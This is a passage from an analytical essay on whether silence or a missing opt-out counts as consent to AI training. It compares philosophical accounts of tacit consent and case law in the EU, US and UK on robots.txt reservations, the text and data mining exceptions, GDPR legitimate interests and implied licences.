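Publishers have a stronger claim when the contract covers the use, although Cambridge University Press chose to ask its authors anyway. By Simmons's standard, when the press asks only a volume's editors, their agreement binds the chapter authors only if those authors had let the editors make such decisions.

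Collecting societies, which license works and share out the fees among their members, may be the most promising representatives. Simmons describes how consent theorists explained majority rule by saying that people first agree unanimously to form a community and are then bound by the majority's choices. A society could use the same structure if musicians joined knowing that members would vote on AI licences and that they could withdraw their own works. One letter a year from an organisation they know would also be easier to deal with than notices from 40 companies, which partly answers Solove. The society would still need to tell members who joined long ago to collect radio royalties about this new power before it could count their silence as consent.

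Representation can't solve every case. Hutiri and colleagues point out that one recording may have several singers, a songwriter, a producer and sound engineers, and that some traditional songs can't be traced to an individual author. In organ donation, relatives provide a check that web crawling lacks. Families in England have no legal veto, but doctors talk to them before going ahead, and they can report an objection that the dead person never registered.

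### One refusal rate under each account

Suppose 10,000 developers have code in a dataset, all of it under licences they chose, and 300 of them opt out, an uptake of 3%. Opting out is easy, free and effective, and the notice came well before training. The table compares two versions of this case, one in which 6,000 developers read the notice, including all those who opted out, and one in which only 400 did.

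| Account | Code available if 6,000 read the notice | Code available if 400 read it |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons: informed silence is consent | 5,700 developers | 100 developers |
| MacKay: silence is not actual consent | None by consent | None by consent |
| Normative consent: refusing would be wrong, but explicit refusals bind | 9,700 developers | 9,700 developers |
| The licence already gave permission | 10,000 developers | 10,000 developers |

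Saunders's account of tacit consent gives roughly the same numbers as Simmons's, since Saunders also requires that people be informed. Applying De Wispelaere's test would take a survey of the developers who said nothing.

Under normative consent and the licence argument, where companies would most like to use the 3% refusal rate, silent developers' code is available regardless of how many others refused. Under Simmons's account the rate matters, but only alongside the number of developers who read the notice. A rate of 3% is consistent with 5,700 consents or with 100. It would support a claim of widespread consent only if the company could also show that most developers had known about the dataset in time to opt out.

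Even then, silence would count as consent only for the developers who knew about the notice. Giesbertz and colleagues warn against confusing a majority's approval with each person's right to decide. In the better of the two cases, 5,700 developers have consented by staying silent, but they can't consent for the 4,000 who never saw the notice.

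## Does the law treat a missing opt-out as consent?

Most laws that let companies train on the work of people who haven't opted out don't treat their silence as consent. EU copyright law has an exception for automated analysis, American courts ask whether a use is fair, and EU data protection law lets a company weigh its own interests against its users'. So someone who never heard of an opt-out is in much the same legal position as someone who considered it and decided not to use it.

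Courts have occasionally accepted silence as consent to copying, and the conditions they set resemble Simmons's.

### Silence and exceptions in EU copyright law

Copying a work normally requires the rightholder's permission, so copyright is usually opt-in. In 2012 France departed from this for books published before 2001 that were no longer on sale. A public database listed the books, and if nobody objected within six months, a collecting society could license digital editions. Two authors, Marc Soulier and Sara Doke, challenged the scheme, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled against it in 2016.

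The judges accepted that authors can consent without saying so, but only if someone has told each of them about the planned use and how to prevent it. French law didn't require individual notice, so some authors might never have learned that their books were on the list, and their failure to object didn't show that they agreed. An AI company that crawls millions of websites would fail this test too, because it doesn't notify each owner first.

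EU lawmakers took a different approach in 2019 and removed the need for consent. Article 4 of that year's copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, unless the rightholder has expressly reserved that use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" (Article 4(3)). A photographer who says nothing hasn't granted a licence. The copying is legal because the exception limits what copyright covers. Research organisations have a separate exception under Article 3, which rightholders can't opt out of.

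The Court of Justice has yet to rule on whether Article 4 covers the training of generative AI. In the first case to raise the question, Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, accuses Google of using its articles to train the Gemini models and to answer users' questions. In *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, an opinion given on 3 November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar (2026) advises the judges to leave the training questions aside because nothing shows that Google trained on the articles. For completeness, he adds that the mining exception generally permits training. The judges are still deliberating and, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), aren't bound by his opinion.

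Google also argued that publishers who leave their articles open to everyone implicitly consent to a chatbot reusing them. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Szpunar rejected this. *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026) gives his reason, which is that Google collects pages for search and for its chatbot with the same bots, so a publisher that blocks them may damage its place in the search results. Staying silent to avoid that harm isn't consent. Szpunar's reasoning will weaken as Google separates its controls, though. Site owners can already use Google-Extended to keep their pages out of Gemini's answers without leaving search, and Google could argue in a later case that an informed publisher had a safe way to refuse.

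### What counts as a reservation

Under Article 4, an objection has legal force only if it is expressed in a valid form. Article 53(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to identify and respect these opt-outs, which EU law calls rights reservations. Neither law lists the accepted forms, and national courts have disagreed about them, as Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) and Lawenda describe.

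| Court | Form of refusal | Did the court accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg Regional Court, 2024 | Ordinary sentences in a website's terms | Probably, in a remark that didn't decide the case |
| Amsterdam District Court, 2024 | robots.txt that excluded only certain AI crawlers | No |
| Budapest Court of Appeal, 2024 | robots.txt | Yes |
| Danish Maritime and Commercial Court, 2025 | Ban on scraping in a published policy | Yes |
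| Hamburg Higher Regional Court, 2025 | Ordinary sentences in a website's terms | No, by the technology of 2021 |

Both Hamburg rulings concern a suit by Robert Kneschke, a stock photographer, against LAION, the non-profit behind the LAION-5B dataset. LAION had downloaded one of his pictures from an agency's website to check whether its caption matched. The agency's terms restricted automated use of the site. According to Freshfields' *AI training copyright part 2*, LAION argued, among other things, that Kneschke had implicitly consented. Both courts dismissed the claim under the mining exceptions, so they didn't need to rely on consent.

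The appeal court decided in December 2025 that a reservation is machine-readable only if software can interpret it and automatically leave the work out. The agency's terms didn't mention text and data mining, so software would have had to interpret their wording to detect that they covered it. The judges considered what software could do in the second half of 2021, when LAION made the copy. Language models can now interpret such sentences, and Open Future doubts that a court would reach the same result in a dispute from 2025. The same terms might therefore be a valid refusal today.

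By the Amsterdam court's reasoning, owners who block crawlers by name may not have reserved their rights against companies they didn't list. Many of the owners in Lawenda's survey who blocked by name listed only one company's crawlers. National laws also differ. Germany accepts only machine-readable reservations for works online, and Poland also requires metadata. Slovakia's law doesn't require any particular form, although Slovak courts have to interpret it in line with the directive.

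It is also unclear whether a platform's default counts as a reservation, because Article 4(3) refers to reservations by rightholders. In Kneschke's case, the agency had written the terms, and the appeal court attributed its reservation to the photographer because the agency was his contractual licensee. Wolters Kluwer's *Kneschke vs. LAION* reports that the lower court had also let him rely on his licensee's opt-out. These rulings should help photographers whose agencies opt out on their behalf.

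It may not help the merchants on Shoptet, which doesn't sell its customers' pictures or texts. Lawenda considers the question legally open, and the answer would settle the status of most opt-outs on the Czech and Slovak lists. A merchant who read about the default and kept it would have a stronger claim than one who never opened the settings. But their robots.txt files look identical, so a cautious AI company has to treat both as reservations.

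Two decisions could soon make the rules clearer. Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's further appeal on 3 September 2026, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Fotograf klagt am Bundesgerichtshof gegen KI-Training* (2026), and will rule on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). The European Commission is also preparing a list of opt-out protocols that model providers should follow. It held a consultation from December 2025 to January 2026, and *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?* by CEPIC, the picture agencies' trade body, summarises the responses. The Commission had not published the list by October 2026, and the law firm CMS expects updates at least every two years. Refusals in other forms may still be valid after the list is published, because the EU's code of practice for AI providers preserves reservations that rightholders express by other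 appropriate means.

### Personal data and Meta's legitimate interest

Data protection law is much stricter about what counts as consent. Recital 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) rules out "silence, pre-ticked boxes or inactivity" as consent. In 2019 the Court of Justice applied this principle to Planet49, whose online lottery had a pre-ticked box accepting advertising cookies. The judges noted that nobody could tell whether someone who left the box ticked had agreed to the cookies or had even read the text beside it.

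Companies that train on users' posts by default need a legal basis other than consent, and Meta relies on legitimate interests. To use this basis, a company must have a lawful aim, need the data to achieve it, and show that the users' interests don't outweigh its own. Article 21 of the GDPR gives people a right to object for reasons relating to their own situation, and the company must then stop using their data unless it has compelling grounds to continue. A user who doesn't object has not consented, so the company must still pass the test for that user's data.

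In May 2025 the consumer advice centre of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop Meta's AI training. The court refused on 23 May, four days before the training was due to start. It accepted that training needs large amounts of data that nobody can reliably anonymise in full, so a less intrusive method wouldn't work as well. It then weighed Meta's interests against the users', taking several safeguards into account. Meta had announced the plan in 2024 and notified users in its apps, the training data left out identifiers such as names and email addresses, and users could keep their posts out by objecting or by making them private.

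So the ability to object helped Meta win as a protection for users, not as evidence of what they wanted. A form that didn't work would have weakened Meta's case even if nobody had tried to use it. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, had suggested that developers offer an unconditional opt-out and wait a reasonable time before using the data. Meta partly followed this suggestion in 2025 by not asking users why they objected.

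The Cologne ruling is only a quick assessment in an urgent procedure. The judges gave Meta credit for sending notices, but noyb's survey found that many of Meta's German users hadn't heard of the plan, so they couldn't use their right to object. A notice in the app also couldn't reach people without an account who appear in other people's public posts.

Later in 2025 another German court, the Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court (2025), refused a consumer association's application for an urgent order against Meta for a different reason. It held that the association had lost the right to urgent relief by waiting from the announcement until the conduct began, and set the limit at one month if the association could have applied earlier. The association lost this remedy by staying silent, which is different from consenting to Meta's conduct.

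In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to recognise legitimate interests as a legal basis for AI development, with an unconditional right to object. Member states' governments have been negotiating the wider package that includes this proposal. If the final law keeps the unconditional right, users everywhere in the EU could refuse without giving reasons.

### Fair use and implied licences in the United States

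American copyright law has no general opt-out for AI training. A company that copies a work without permission can argue fair use, and the judge weighs four factors, including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the work. The owner's consent isn't one of them, since a company with permission wouldn't need the defence.

The first rulings on AI training, all from 2025, followed this pattern. Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, though keeping a library of pirated copies was not, and Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on the evidence before him. Stephanos Bibas ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used a rival's legal summaries to build a competing research tool. None of the three based his decision on whether the owners had tried to opt out. The question would hardly have made sense in the book cases, because both companies got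 copies from pirate sites, Anthropic also bought and scanned printed books, and an author can't put a robots.txt file on a pirated copy or a printed book.

A missing opt-out can still matter under a separate defence, implied licence, in which a court infers permission from the owner's conduct. The leading example is *Field v. Google* (2006). Blake Field, a lawyer, posted 51 of his works on a website, then sued Google for showing stored copies of the pages through "Cached" links next to its search results. Field knew that a noarchive tag would have prevented this and deliberately left it out. He had also written a robots.txt file that admitted all crawlers. A federal court in Nevada found that he had granted Google a licence by his conduct, and also accepted several other defences, including fair use.

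Field's silence was unusually good evidence of consent because he knew what Google would do with the pages, knew how to stop it, and would have given up nothing by doing so. The court believed that he had set up the site to manufacture a claim. Few site owners without a rule against GPTBot are in his position. A publisher whose lawyers discussed the crawler in September 2023 and decided not to block it comes close, but OpenAI couldn't use that decision to justify copies it made before it published the crawler's name.

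Later courts have limited the argument. In 2008 a Pennsylvania court accepted an implied licence in a similar case against Yahoo, but thought the owner might have withdrawn it by suing. In 2013 Judge Denise Cote rejected the argument in a case that the Associated Press brought against Meltwater, a news monitoring company. Meltwater pointed out that the websites carrying the agency's stories had not blocked its crawler in robots.txt. Cote saw no basis for inferring an agreement from this, and worried that ruling otherwise would push owners to shut out useful crawlers too. Szpunar raised a similar objection thirteen years later. Cote's reasoning seems more persuasive for AI training than the reasoning in *Field*, because permission to display a stored copy doesn't obviously extend to training a model on it.

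An explicit refusal also has limited force in the United States. In December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein dismissed a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI had illegally bypassed an access control by ignoring robots.txt, reasoning that the file is more like a sign than a lock. Ziff Davis could still pursue its ordinary copyright claims, but the ruling means that a robots.txt opt-out can amount to little more than a request in New York, even though the same text can reserve a legal right in Germany.

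### The United Kingdom's abandoned preference

British law does not treat a missing opt-out as consent. Its exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research, so a company that trains a commercial model in Britain needs a licence even if the owner has not objected. The government proposed replacing this rule with an opt-out, but the plan drew very little support in its consultation. In March 2026 the government reported that it no longer had a preferred option and wanted more evidence before changing the law.

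In Britain, companies therefore can't treat a missing opt-out as consent to commercial training, but they can train elsewhere. Getty Images sued Stability AI in London but dropped its main training claim during the trial because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court held that the finished model was not an infringing copy because it didn't store the pictures. So the British rule may do little for a photographer whose work is used to train a model abroad.

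### Where refusal rates could matter

In American class actions, a court can consider how many people opted out. A settlement binds everyone in the group who doesn't opt out, which the Supreme Court accepted in 1985 on the condition that members get notice and a chance to leave. In 2011 Judge Denny Chin rejected a settlement that would have let Google sell digital copies of out-of-print books unless the copyright owners objected. One of his reasons was that owners would have had to opt out. About 6,800 authors and publishers had opted out of the settlement. They were a small part of the group, but Chin considered the number extremely high for a class action. He compared it with how many people usually respond to such notices, which is a fairer test than asking whether a majority refused.

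In data protection cases, the share of users who opt out could help show whether the opt-out works as a safeguard, provided the regulator also knows how many users read the notice. Regulators can order companies to hand over these numbers, which outsiders usually can't get.

An implied licence depends on what one owner knew, so an opt-out rate for the whole web is almost useless as evidence of one. The history of the owner's robots.txt file would be better evidence for a company. A newspaper that blocked GPTBot in 2023 and didn't add ClaudeBot until 2025 plainly knew how to refuse in between. But it may not have known that ClaudeBot existed, and a judge who agreed with Cote would want more evidence of consent than a missing line in the file.

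Refusals can also help to show that a market for training licences exists, as when a publisher blocks a crawler and lifts the block after signing a paid contract. Bibas counted harm to a potential market for training data against Ross, while Alsup and Chhabria declined to count lost training fees. Szpunar thinks his interpretation leaves publishers in a "strong bargaining position" towards chatbot companies, because publishers can block scraping and chatbots need news. Schrepel counts 34 statements about the market in Szpunar's opinion, 18 of them unsourced, and argues that a publisher that leaves loses readers while the chatbot uses another source. Meng Liu's finding that almost no publishers left Google's AI Overviews fits Schrepel's account better, although some may have stayed because they valued the citations.

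Lawmakers could use opt-out rates more directly than judges could, because lawmakers set the default. The 2019 directive provides for a Commission review, starting in June 2026 at the earliest. Article 4 rests on the idea that rightholders who object can reserve their rights, and counting robots.txt files can't test that. To test it, the Commission could sample domains at random from the national registries, ask the owners whether they object to AI training and know how to refuse it, and compare their answers with their robots.txt files.
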